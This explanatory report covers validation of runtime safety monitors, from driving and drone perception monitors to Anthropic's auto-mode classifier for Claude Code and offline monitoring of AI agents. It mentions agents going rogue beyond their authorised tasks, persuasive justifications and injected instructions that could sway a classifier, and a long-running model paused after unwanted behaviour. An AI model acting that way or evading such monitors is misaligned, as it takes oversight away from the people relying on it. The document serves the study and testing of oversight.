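# Independent validation of AI safety monitors: what public datasets and simulators can show before deployment

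## What is a runtime safety monitor, and what does validating one mean?

A runtime safety monitor is a component that watches an AI system during operation and raises an alarm or intervenes when it classifies the situation as unsafe. The monitored system may be a neural network that drives a car, a vision model that picks a landing site for a drone, or a language model that runs commands on someone's computer. Engineers used such monitors well before deep learning, under names like safety kernel and safety bag. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why learned systems need them: a model that learns from examples has no well-defined specification, its workings are hard to trace, its range of possible inputs is too large to test in full, and neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. Testing before deployment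 will therefore leave some errors in place, and the monitor is meant to keep them from causing accidents.

The usual argument for trusting a monitor more than the system it checks is that checking an output is easier than producing it. *Safe Perception* (2022), a paper on monitors for automated vehicles, compares monitoring to confirming the answer to a complex equation, which usually takes less work than deriving it. A small monitor can also run on safety-certified hardware, which tends to be less powerful than the computers that run large neural networks.

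### From signal to action

Most monitors turn an input signal into a score for how dangerous the situation is, then trigger an action if the score exceeds a set threshold. One common design for camera images uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The score is the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. A large difference suggests that the image is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the monitored model was trained.

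Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, paired a braking monitor with a learned driving controller in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The controller is a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands. The monitor contains no machine learning and has its own sensor, a lidar, which uses laser light to measure distances to points around the car. The monitor uses two consecutive measurements to track objects and estimate how fast the car is approaching whatever is ahead. If the car comes closer than the minimum safe distance to an object and the controller has not braked, the monitor triggers emergency braking.

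The threshold determines how early a monitor intervenes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a stationary obstacle is 20 metres ahead in one measurement and 19 metres ahead a tenth of a second later, so the car is closing at 10 metres per second. If braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs v²/2a = 10²/(2 × 7), or about 7 metres, to stop. The monitor can use stopping distance divided by the remaining gap as its score, which here is 7/19, or about 0.4. With a threshold of 1, the monitor brakes at the last physically possible moment and leaves no room for reaction time or a wet road. With a threshold of 0.5, it brakes about 14 metres from the obstacle, but it also brakes for some obstacles the controller was about to handle itself.

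When the controller errs, this monitor can fail by missing the obstacle, or by detecting it and braking without preventing the crash. Terrosi and colleagues therefore judge the whole intervention and distinguish four outcomes: the car is safe and the monitor stays silent, the monitor intervenes needlessly, the monitor prevents a crash, or the car crashes. Coverage is the share of would-be accidents that the monitor prevents. The miss rate is narrower. It is the share of hazardous cases in which the monitor stays silent, so an alarm that comes too late does not count as a miss.

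A monitor of a software agent checks quite different material, such as tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, fetch a web page or change a file. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, is a language model that acts through these calls. In its original default mode, it asks the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces the human approver and checks tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August 14.

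In the original design, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the verdict. It also removes tool outputs, which may carry hostile instructions from a web page or file. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier's input does not show whether the agent found the job's name in a query or made it up.

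The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first gives a one-word verdict under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". The same model reviews the input again only if the filter flags the action, using step-by-step reasoning to weed out false alarms. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent lists the branches on the remote server and issues a command to delete them. The classifier should block that command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only local copies. When the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a human takes over.

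This description contains no numerical threshold, but the wording of the instruction has the same effect. A cautious sentence in the first stage makes an alarm more likely, and the request for careful reasoning in the second makes one less likely. Editing either sentence therefore changes the effective threshold.

Simplicity is also a stronger reason to trust the braking rule than the agent classifier. An engineer can read the braking rule line by line. The classifier is itself a large language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version that Anthropic first described) and has much the same opacity that made a monitor necessary, so confidence in it has to come mostly from tests. A simple rule probably could not replace it, because the classifier has to judge whether the user authorised an action. Simple rules are also limited in driving, though less severely. Ferreira and colleagues point out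 that a laser signal alone cannot separate pedestrians from moving vehicles, and a car that stops for every sensed object is too conservative to be much use.

The action a monitor triggers carries its own risks. A monitor can switch to a simpler controller, hand over to a human or brake. Ferreira and colleagues note that a handover is hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction, and that an emergency stop may be unsafe on a highway. A false alarm can also cause an accident, for example if the vehicle brakes hard and another car hits it from behind.

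### Online and offline monitors

Both examples are online monitors, which can stop an action before it does harm. An offline monitor reviews the record afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how AI companies use offline monitors on the agents that do their internal work, including safety research and model training. A separate model reads transcripts of the agents' actions and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether it is concerning and decide how to respond.

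An offline monitor can run longer and read more context, and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time without interrupting the work. But the action has already happened by the time the monitor flags it. That may be acceptable for harm that is reversible or builds up slowly, but much less so for a deleted production database. Validating an offline monitor also requires different evidence. GovAI asks companies to report the monitored share (the fraction of a system's activity that the monitor covers), the time between an attack and its detection, how many test attacks reach a human reviewer, and how many of those the reviewers escalate. If the monitor flags an attack transcript but a later filter discards it, the pipeline as a whole has missed the attack.

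An online monitor can assess a sequence of actions together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works alone for long periods. The monitor reads the whole trajectory, meaning all the actions so far, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome the user would not approve. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Some steps will already have run by then, so this kind of monitor may stop a harmful sequence only after it has begun.

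### Verification, validation and certification

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. In its systems engineering guidance, NASA describes verification as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in the intended environment. NIST, the US standards institute, takes its definition from the ISO 9000 standard, which ties validation to objective evidence for "a specific intended use or application".

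A monitor can pass verification but fail validation if its rule does not fully capture the safety goal it was written to meet. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot in a factory, where the goal is that the robot must not collide with a human. The rule compares the robot's braking distance with its distance from any obstacle that a laser senses. Verification establishes that the monitor applies this rule correctly, but it cannot establish that people are safe, because the robot could follow the rule exactly and still hit a worker who steps out from behind a shelf, inside the braking distance.

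Verification can establish even less about the agent classifier. Engineers can check that tool outputs never reach the classifier, or that a third denial in a row stops the session. But nobody can list every action a user would not have wanted, so the most important question, whether the classifier catches those actions, has to be answered by validation.

Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product or process meets stated requirements. Ferreira and colleagues describe a proposed scheme for self-driving vehicles with three parties: an applicant who seeks approval for a specific vehicle, an assessor who examines it, and an authority that sets the requirements and approves the vehicle for road testing. Validation supplies evidence for certification but is not itself certification. Anthropic drew on its own tests and tests by outside firms when it made its classifier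 the default, but this was a company's release decision rather than a certification.

### The parts of a validation claim

The claim "the monitor catches 98% of hazards" leaves out too much to be checked. A complete claim, again with invented numbers, might read: "On dry city streets at up to 50 km/h, release 2.1 of the braking monitor, running with build 40 of the controller and a threshold of 0.5, misses at most 2% of hazardous situations and raises an alarm in at most 0.1% of harmless ones, with 95% confidence in each bound."

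Learned monitors change often. After outside testers attacked the agent classifier, Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Results from before that change therefore describe an older monitor. In a comparison with a rival product, Anthropic gives the exact version of each product and notes that the rival had since released an update that could change the results.

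A monitor's coverage depends on which hazards the monitored system creates. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) state in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that their performance measures hold only for a specific model in a specific domain. They doubt that an evaluation independent of both is realistic for safety-critical uses.

The **operational domain** is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For a vehicle, these are the road types, geography, speeds and weather. For an agent, they are the users, tasks, tools and computer systems. The test cases have to represent that domain, and Guerin and colleagues warn that claiming they do needs strong justification in practice, partly because nobody knows the domain's exact boundaries in advance. Customers can also edit the list of services that the agent classifier treats as trusted, so two companies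 running the same release may in effect be running different monitors in different domains.

**The threshold and the two error rates** should be reported together, because lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms. A monitor that always sounds an alarm has a miss rate of zero. Each rate is also specific to the cases used to measure it. Anthropic warns that a miss rate measured on synthetic attacks, which testers built to find weaknesses, is not the miss rate on real traffic.

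A monitor that misses one hazard in five will still catch all ten hazards in a test about one time in ten, if the hazards are independent. A clean result on a handful of cases therefore gives little confidence that the monitor is reliable.

If some activity bypasses the monitor, the claim should also include the share of activity that is monitored. For example, Claude Code's file reads and its edits inside the project folder run without a classifier check, so the classifier's error rates don't cover them. A claim about an offline monitor should also include the detection lag.

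### The stages of evidence

Evidence for such a claim usually accumulates in stages, from cheap and controlled to costly and realistic:

1. **Recorded data** let one observe whether the monitor's alarms match the labels on cases whose outcome or correct answer is already known.
2. **Closed-loop simulation**, in which an alarm changes what happens next, lets one observe whether the intervention comes early enough to avert the accident.
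3. **Physical trials** let one observe how real sensors, brakes and computing delays affect the monitor under controlled conditions.
4. **Shadow operation**, which runs the monitor on live activity without letting it act, lets one observe how often it would raise an alarm in ordinary use.
5. **Limited release** lets one observe how the monitored system and its users respond once the alarms have consequences.

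Recorded data cannot show whether braking after an alarm would have helped, because the recording carries on unchanged. A closed-loop simulator can repeat the same trip with and without the monitor, but if a false alarm slows the car early in the trip, the car may never meet the hazard being tested. Terrosi and colleagues handled this by replaying the controller's recorded actions and logging the monitor's alerts with braking disabled. They enabled the brakes only for the last two seconds before the known crash.

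Software agents have no brakes or lidar to test, so their closest equivalent to a physical trial is a run with real tools on an isolated system. The later stages apply to software agents more directly. Anthropic first offered its classifier as a research preview on a single subscription plan, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and later extended it to other customers.

Evidence from a late stage can also be used at an earlier one. OpenAI gave a long-running model limited internal use, then paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. It built new evaluations from those incidents and added the trajectory monitor. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. These replays were less exact than a simulated car trip, because randomness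 and imperfect reconstruction of the environment meant that the model did not necessarily attempt the same action again.

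## Which measurements show that a monitor makes a system safer?

Most published tests label each case hazardous or harmless and count how often the monitor's alarms match the labels. But a monitor can do well on these tests and still prevent few accidents, or prevent them mainly by stopping the system from doing its job.

### Detection metrics

A monitor's detection rate, or recall, is the share of hazardous cases it catches, so a 5% miss rate means a 95% detection rate. Both rates give every hazard the same weight. Guerin and colleagues point out that a car that mistakes a 30 speed limit for a 20 is in much less danger than one that mistakes a stop sign for a 30 speed limit, yet each mistake counts as one error.

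The miss rate also depends on what the testers count as an error. A network that predicts steering angles is always slightly off, so testers have to choose how large a deviation counts as an error. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for a model that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They accepted a detection only if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least 70% (shared area divided by combined area). Most applications require 50%, so the stricter cutoff left more errors for the monitor to find.

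The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which the monitor raises an alarm. How often alarms occur also depends on how many cases the monitor checks. At ten camera images per second, a 1% false-alarm rate per image produces about six false alarms a minute. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026), a study of a safety gate for automated driving, therefore reports false triggers per minute. A revised version of the gate triggered twice in 5.86 minutes of city driving without conflicts, or about once every three minutes. On highway recordings, which were outside its intended domain, it triggered 7.5 times a minute. The comparison is rough because the recordings had different sampling rates.

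Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Operators notice it most directly, because most alarms are false when precision is low. But precision depends on how common hazards are, and a test set may contain far more of them than real operation does.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarises a monitor's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means the monitor does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. But a deployed monitor runs at one threshold, and two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the thresholds they use.

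The false-alarm rate at 95% detection describes one point on that curve. The testers lower the threshold until the monitor catches 95% of the hazardous cases, then report the share of harmless cases that also trigger it. This rate doesn't show which 5% the monitor misses, and those cases could be scattered at random or include every pedestrian at night. The testers also need the test labels to find this threshold, so nobody could have set it in advance.

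### When hazards are rare

Suppose that 1 decision in 10,000 is hazardous, and a monitor has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. A million decisions then give these counts:

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 |

Fewer than 1% of the monitor's alarms in operation are real. In a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless cases, the same monitor would have a precision of 99%. For half of its alarms in operation to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

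Accuracy, the share of cases that the monitor classifies correctly, is even less useful here. This monitor has an accuracy of 99.0%, while one that never raises an alarm has 99.99%. The AUROC has a related problem, because 99% of the curve's horizontal axis covers false-alarm rates above 1%, which give a precision below 1% in this example. Ferreira and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when one class is much rarer than the other. This measure is better, but it still depends on the mix of cases in the test.

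Some test sets try to reproduce a realistic mix. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors for coding agents on a set of runs in which 8.1% are rogue, meaning that the agent departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. The monitor in the example would have a precision of about 89% on that mix. That figure would be a fair forecast for an agent that goes rogue in one run out of twelve, but it would be far too high if the rate were one in ten thousand.

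Even if the 10,094 alarms from a million decisions only go to a human reviewer, checking them takes about 505 hours at three minutes each.

### Measuring the whole system

Guerin and colleagues propose three metrics that compare the system with and without its monitor. Safety Gain (SG) is the hazard that the monitor removes, Residual Hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and Availability Cost (AC) is the useful work lost because of the monitor. On a test set of n cases, the estimates are:

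- SG = (1/n) Σ [S(f, m; xᵢ) − S(f; xᵢ)]
- RH = (1/n) Σ [S(f*; xᵢ) − S(f, m; xᵢ)]
- AC = (1/n) Σ [M(f; xᵢ) − M(f, m; xᵢ)]

Here f is the monitored model, m is the monitor, f* is an ideal model that makes no errors, and xᵢ is a test case. S is the safety return, which adds up how safe the system is at each later moment of the episode. M is the mission return, which adds up progress on the task in the same way. The exact definitions replace the averages with integrals over the operational domain, weighted by how likely each input is. SG and RH add up to the total hazard created by the unmonitored model's errors, so the sum should be the same for every monitor tested on the same data.

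In the simplest scoring rule, a case is unsafe if the model is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and the system loses a unit of work if the model is right and the monitor raises an alarm. SG is then the number of correct alarms divided by n, RH the number of misses divided by n, and AC the number of false alarms divided by n. The monitor in the rare-hazard example has an SG of 0.000095, an RH of 0.000005 and an AC of about 0.01.

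These estimates require a large, representative test set with correct labels. They also assume that the system would behave safely and complete its mission if perception were perfect, so they leave out any crash that would happen even with an ideal pedestrian detector. Recorded data do not show what an alarm would have changed, so testers also need a rule for estimating S and M from a prediction and an alarm. Guerin and colleagues varied this rule in three experiments.

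| Experiment | What the scoring counts | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, autoencoder monitor | Model errors | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Image classification, classifier-feature monitor | Model errors | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |
| Pedestrian avoidance | Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Pedestrian avoidance | Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone landing | Unsafe candidate zones | 0.805 | 0.195 | n/a |
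| Drone landing | Zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | n/a |

### Image classification

The classification experiment used CIFAR-10, a public collection of small images in ten categories. The monitored network classified 79% of the ordinary test images correctly. Two monitors looked for images with unusual features, one using features from the network itself and the other using features from a separately trained autoencoder. The researchers created hazards by changing the brightness of the ten thousand test images.

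Each monitor was scored separately on finding images that the network misclassified and on finding images with altered brightness. On altered brightness, the autoencoder monitor had a much higher Safety Gain than the other monitor. On misclassified images, its Safety Gain was still higher, but its Availability Cost was twice the other monitor's. It had no information about the network's predictions, so it rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

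The two ways of scoring can give different results because the network may classify a brightened image correctly and get an ordinary one wrong. Scoring by altered brightness counts an alarm on the brightened image as correct and an alarm on the ordinary one as false, which is the reverse of what safety requires. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, by Guerin et al. (2022), reports from experiments on popular datasets that good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those scores fails to identify the one that catches errors best.

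### Pedestrian avoidance

The second experiment used the CARLA driving simulator. A car drives along a city street until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car brakes if its object detector finds a pedestrian in a critical zone ahead. The monitor stops the car if image contrast falls too low or if the detector's bounding boxes are inconsistent between frames, such as when a box suddenly appears in front of the car. The experiment consisted of 53 simulations of 220 time steps each, with twelve kinds of image fault, including smoke, rain and sun flare.

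The monitor looks good when scored frame by frame but much worse when scored by accidents. The detector made errors in about 25% of frames, and the monitor caught three quarters of those errors while raising false alarms in only 6.5% of frames. About 15% of the simulations ended in a crash without the monitor, and the monitor prevented half of those crashes, roughly four out of eight, which is too few for a precise estimate. With the monitor, the car also lost 80% of its running time.

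Availability Cost differs mostly because a false alarm affects only one frame in frame-by-frame scoring but stops the car for the rest of the episode in the simulation. The frame-by-frame score also counts an alarm as a success whenever the detector has made an error, even a harmless one. If the detector misses someone on the pavement and the monitor stops the car, the frame-by-frame score improves even though the trip ends unnecessarily.

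Harmless errors also explain part of the gap in Safety Gain, because catching them prevents no accidents. Even the accident-based score may overstate the monitor's benefit. The researchers assumed that the car stops instantly, from one frame to the next, so an alarm just before impact still prevents the crash. The score also counts an accident as prevented if a false alarm stops the car before it reaches the pedestrian.

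### Drone landing

The third experiment concerned a drone that has lost track of its position and must land in a city. A vision model labels each pixel of an image from the drone's camera with a class such as road, building or tree, then proposes circular landing zones that avoid roads and buildings. The monitor examines each proposed zone again at full resolution and rejects it if it finds a forbidden pixel. If it rejects every zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The test used 70 aerial images from the public UAVid dataset and five altered copies of each, 420 images in all. The researchers did not calculate an Availability Cost because safety is the only goal of an emergency landing.

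The monitor rejected about 80% of the unsafe zones, but it removed only about a third of the hazard (0.108 out of 0.320) at the place where the drone would actually land. The 80% figure ignores false alarms, which can be dangerous. If the monitor rejects the only good zone, the drone may come down by parachute on a road. For some images the Safety Gain was negative, which means the drone would have been safer without the monitor.

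### Comparison with random alarms

Random alarms can produce a positive Safety Gain, so a positive value does not show that a monitor can recognise danger. A monitor that raises an alarm in a random 23% of cases will catch about 23% of the errors and reject about 23% of the correct predictions. The classifier-feature monitor in the CIFAR-10 experiment had the same detection and false-alarm rates, calculated by dividing its results by the number of errors and correct predictions respectively. The autoencoder monitor was somewhat better than chance, with a detection rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 45%. Guerin and colleagues were demonstrating their metrics, not trying to build the best monitors, but a reader who saw only a Safety Gain of 0.074 could easily mistake it for a real benefit.

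The runway monitors do poorly on the same calculation. Dario and colleagues combined a monitor that checked the aircraft's position and attitude, one that looked for unusual images, and one that examined the detector's internal features. Together they caught 48% of the images on which the detector was wrong, but also rejected 39% of those on which it was right. The internal-feature monitor discriminated better on its own, with a detection rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 8%. With mild noise added to the images, the unusual-image monitor left a Residual Hazard of zero, but only because it rejected practically every image. The researchers conclude that the remaining availability is too low for safety-critical use.

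In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) compared five monitors, one of them random, on images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. When they counted all missed objects, the random monitor had the highest Safety Gain, at 0.202. They then counted only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. These occurred in only about 0.5% of images, so no monitor's Safety Gain reached 0.005. The monitor with the highest Safety Gain in their results also had an Availability Cost of 0.77. Their own monitor had an Availability Cost of only 0.03 but prevented none of the dangerous misses. They attribute this to having tested only in conditions where the detector was already reliable.

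These results are too inconsistent to rank monitors that scored close together. SG and RH should have the same sum for every monitor, but in the comparison on all missed objects the sums range from 0.40 to 0.47.

### Alarms that come in time

An alarm helps only if enough time remains to act on it. A car travelling at speed v that can brake at a rate a needs the alarm at least v/(2a) before it would hit the obstacle without braking. If it brakes at 7 m/s², that is 0.7 seconds at 10 metres per second and 2.1 seconds at 30. Computing delays add to this, as does a driver's reaction time if a human has to take over.

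Some driving studies report warning times. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) tested SelfOracle, a monitor based on an autoencoder, in 72 simulations. It predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a 1% false-alarm rate in normal driving. Six seconds would be enough at either speed, but because that is the maximum, an engineer would want to know what share of the crashes came with at least 0.7 or 2.1 seconds of warning.

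*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) used the driving model's own uncertainty as the warning signal. On a dataset with more than 250 simulated failures, it predicted most of them several seconds ahead and detected 6–15% more than SelfOracle and another earlier monitor. Its best version had an F₃ score of 94%. F₃ combines precision and recall, with much more weight on recall, so a monitor that catches every failure can score 94% even if almost four in ten of its alarms are false. That weighting may suit a system where missed failures are much worse than false alarms, but evaluations still need to report both error rates with the score.

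For software agents, Felicia and colleagues measure time in steps. Their Early Intervention Rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which the alarm comes at the first rogue step or within the next three. A guardrail with 847 text-matching rules flagged 86% of the rogue runs in their test, but its Early Intervention Rate was only 0.23, about the same as for alarms at random times (0.24). More than three quarters of its alarms were responses to harmless code, before the agent had done anything wrong. Conventional scoring counts these runs as successes because they were rogue and the monitor flagged them.

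The Early Intervention Rate excludes rogue runs that the monitor never flags. Multiplying it by the detection rate gives the share of all rogue runs caught in time, which for this guardrail is 0.23 × 0.86, or about 20%. The three-step window is also debatable. If the first rogue step deletes a database, an alarm one step later still gets full credit, even though it comes too late to prevent the loss. A window based on when the harm becomes irreversible would better measure whether the monitor can prevent it, but annotators would have to judge that moment separately for each run.

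### Fixing the threshold before the test

Testers who choose the threshold after seeing the test results will make the monitor look better than it is. Suppose a test contains 20 hazardous cases, and the testers set the threshold just below the lowest score the monitor gave any of them. The measured miss rate is zero. But a new hazard from the same source is as likely as any of those 20 to have the lowest score, so the expected miss rate is 1 in 21, or almost 5%.

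To avoid this, engineers can set the threshold on separate data and keep it fixed during the final test. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Guerin and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to reject 30% of the training images. On the evaluation images, the classifier-feature monitor rejected 23% and the autoencoder monitor 49%. A threshold chosen in advance can therefore reject a quite different share of new data, so the final test has to measure that share.

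Held-out data also have to be independent of the data used for development. Dario and colleagues kept all images of each runway in the same part of their dataset, because images of one runway are so similar that a random split would have leaked information between the parts. Felicia and colleagues reserved 216 runs based on types of incident they had not used for training or for writing detection rules.

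Engineers should also set the acceptance limit and the scoring rule before the test. *Gating Before Commitment* judged its false triggers in city driving against a preregistered limit. The scoring rule can matter even more than the threshold. In the pedestrian experiment, changing the rule moved the same monitor's Availability Cost from 0.065 to 0.800. If engineers adjust the threshold after a monitor fails its final test, they have used the test set for tuning and need to test the new setting on fresh cases.

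## How many test cases does a safety claim need?

When a monitor catches every hazard in a test, the number of hazards determines how high its miss rate could still plausibly be.

Let p be the miss rate and n the number of hazardous cases. If the cases are independent, the monitor catches all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

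For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A monitor with a higher miss rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of no misses in n cases, which is what "95% confidence" means here. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular monitor has a miss rate below 3/n.

If a monitor misses none of 300 hazardous cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no misses. With ten cases and no misses, the bound is about 26%, calculated with the exact formula because the 3/n approximation is poor for so few cases.

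Only hazardous cases count towards n when bounding the miss rate. A test set of 10,000 images that includes 100 hazards can support, at best, a claim that the miss rate is below 3%. The same formula bounds the false-alarm rate, using the number of harmless cases as n, so a claim of at most 2% misses and 0.1% false alarms needs about 150 hazardous and 3,000 harmless cases, all classified correctly. If one decision in 10,000 is hazardous, it takes about three million decisions in ordinary operation to produce 300 hazards, although rare-event sampling in a simulator can produce them faster.

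### When the monitor misses one or two

A miss raises the bound but does not invalidate the test. With one miss, the bound is the p at which the probability of at most one miss is 5%, and with two misses, it is the p at which the probability of at most two is 5%.

| Misses | Approximate bound | Bound with 300 hazards | Hazards needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 473 |
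| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 628 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan for 299 hazards, see one miss, and extend the test to 473, hoping to see no more. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Trying many versions also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If a team tests 20 versions of a classifier prompt, each with a 1% miss rate and each on its own 300 hazards, on average one version will have no misses.

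A test that allows no misses also often fails good monitors. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets a 1% claim, but it would get through 300 hazards without a miss only 22% of the time. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of the time, or 97% of the time in the larger test that allows two misses. A developer who has only 300 cases therefore needs a monitor with a true miss rate several times lower than the claimed rate to be likely to pass.

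### Cases that resemble each other

The formula assumes that test cases are independent, but many test sets badly violate this assumption. A three-second clip of one pedestrian at ten frames per second contains 30 images, but if the monitor recognises the pedestrian in the first image, it will probably do so in the other 29. The pedestrian experiment by Guerin and colleagues produced 11,660 frames but only 53 trips.

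In a standard approximation from survey sampling, n cases in groups of m count as about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. If a monitor misses none of 3,000 hazardous frames, drawn from 100 clips of 30 frames each, and ρ = 0, the frames count as 3,000 cases and support a miss rate below 0.1%. The bound rises to 1.5% if ρ = 0.5 (about 194 cases) and to 3% if ρ = 1 (100 cases). A test with no misses can't be used to estimate ρ for misses, so the cautious choice is to count clips. Even that overstates the number of independent cases if one car filmed all the clips on the same wet afternoon.

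Prompts built from templates have the same problem. A tester who fills 20 templates with 50 different objects gets 1,000 prompts. If the guardrail classifier responds mainly to the template's wording, a test with no misses counts as about 20 cases, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 14%, not the 0.3% obtained by counting every prompt. The problem is more extreme when a tester repeats one scenario. A deterministic simulator returns the same result every time. Runs with a language-model agent do differ, and 300 runs with no misses support a miss rate below 1% in that scenario, but they still count as a single case for any claim about other scenarios.

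It helps to define a case in the same unit as the claim. If the claim is about encounters with pedestrians, each encounter is one case, however many frames it lasts.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examined what happens when an assessor isn't sure that outcomes are independent. In their model of a vehicle monitor, the chance of an error on each decision can depend on the outcome of the previous one. They calculated the lowest confidence the assessor could justify, after a run with no errors, that the monitor errs on fewer than 1% of decisions. This confidence rises at first as the run gets longer. With any doubt about independence, however, it eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean run also fits a poor monitor in a long stretch of easy conditions. This is a worst-case result,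 and the fall comes later when the doubt is small, but an assessor still can't make up for doubtful independence by extending the same kind of run.

### Rare accidents

Claims about accidents of the whole vehicle, which a driving monitor is supposed to reduce, need many more cases. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that an autonomous vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. This is the zero-failure bound again, with miles as the cases: 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million.

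A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. If fatalities do occur, the required distance grows. If a vehicle is in fact 20% safer than human drivers, showing that it is safer takes about 5 billion miles, with about 43 expected fatalities. Estimating a human-level fatality rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about fatalities and injuries before release.

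In the 2025 mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one contributor objects to the size of the fleet. If 100,000 cars each drive an hour a day on 250 days a year, they cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and, by the same arithmetic, 275 million in under six months. The sums are right, but a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already deployed its product, and the public carries the risk while the evidence accumulates. A vehicle exactly as safe as a human driver would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles. The miles must also come from one version of the vehicle in stable conditions, unless there is an argument for combining versions. In a reply, a researcher who worked on a follow-up to the RAND calculation defends such best-case estimates as a check on overoptimism, because a claim that fails even when every mile counts as relevant evidence cannot succeed under less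 favourable assumptions.

### Ultra-reliable software

Aviation engineers met this problem decades earlier. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system that is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a single copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years on average to produce the first failure, and the paper notes that such systems are so expensive that more than ten copies can rarely be tested. Establishing the failure rate with 95% confidence would take three times as long, even if no copy failed during the test.

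Another approach is to repair faults as engineers find them and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the experimenters removed bugs. If the trend held, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

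Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. Confidence in the repaired version has to come from running it for a long time without failure. Engineers who fix a miss in a monitor therefore cannot simply add the cases it handled correctly before the fix to those it handles correctly afterward.

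Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by a different route. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the software run for t hours without failing. The observer should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. To expect a median of 10⁹ hours before the next failure, the observer would first need to see 10⁹ hours without a failure. Someone who believes in a median of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must have essentially believed it before the test.

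According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing most strongly at its highest integrity level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

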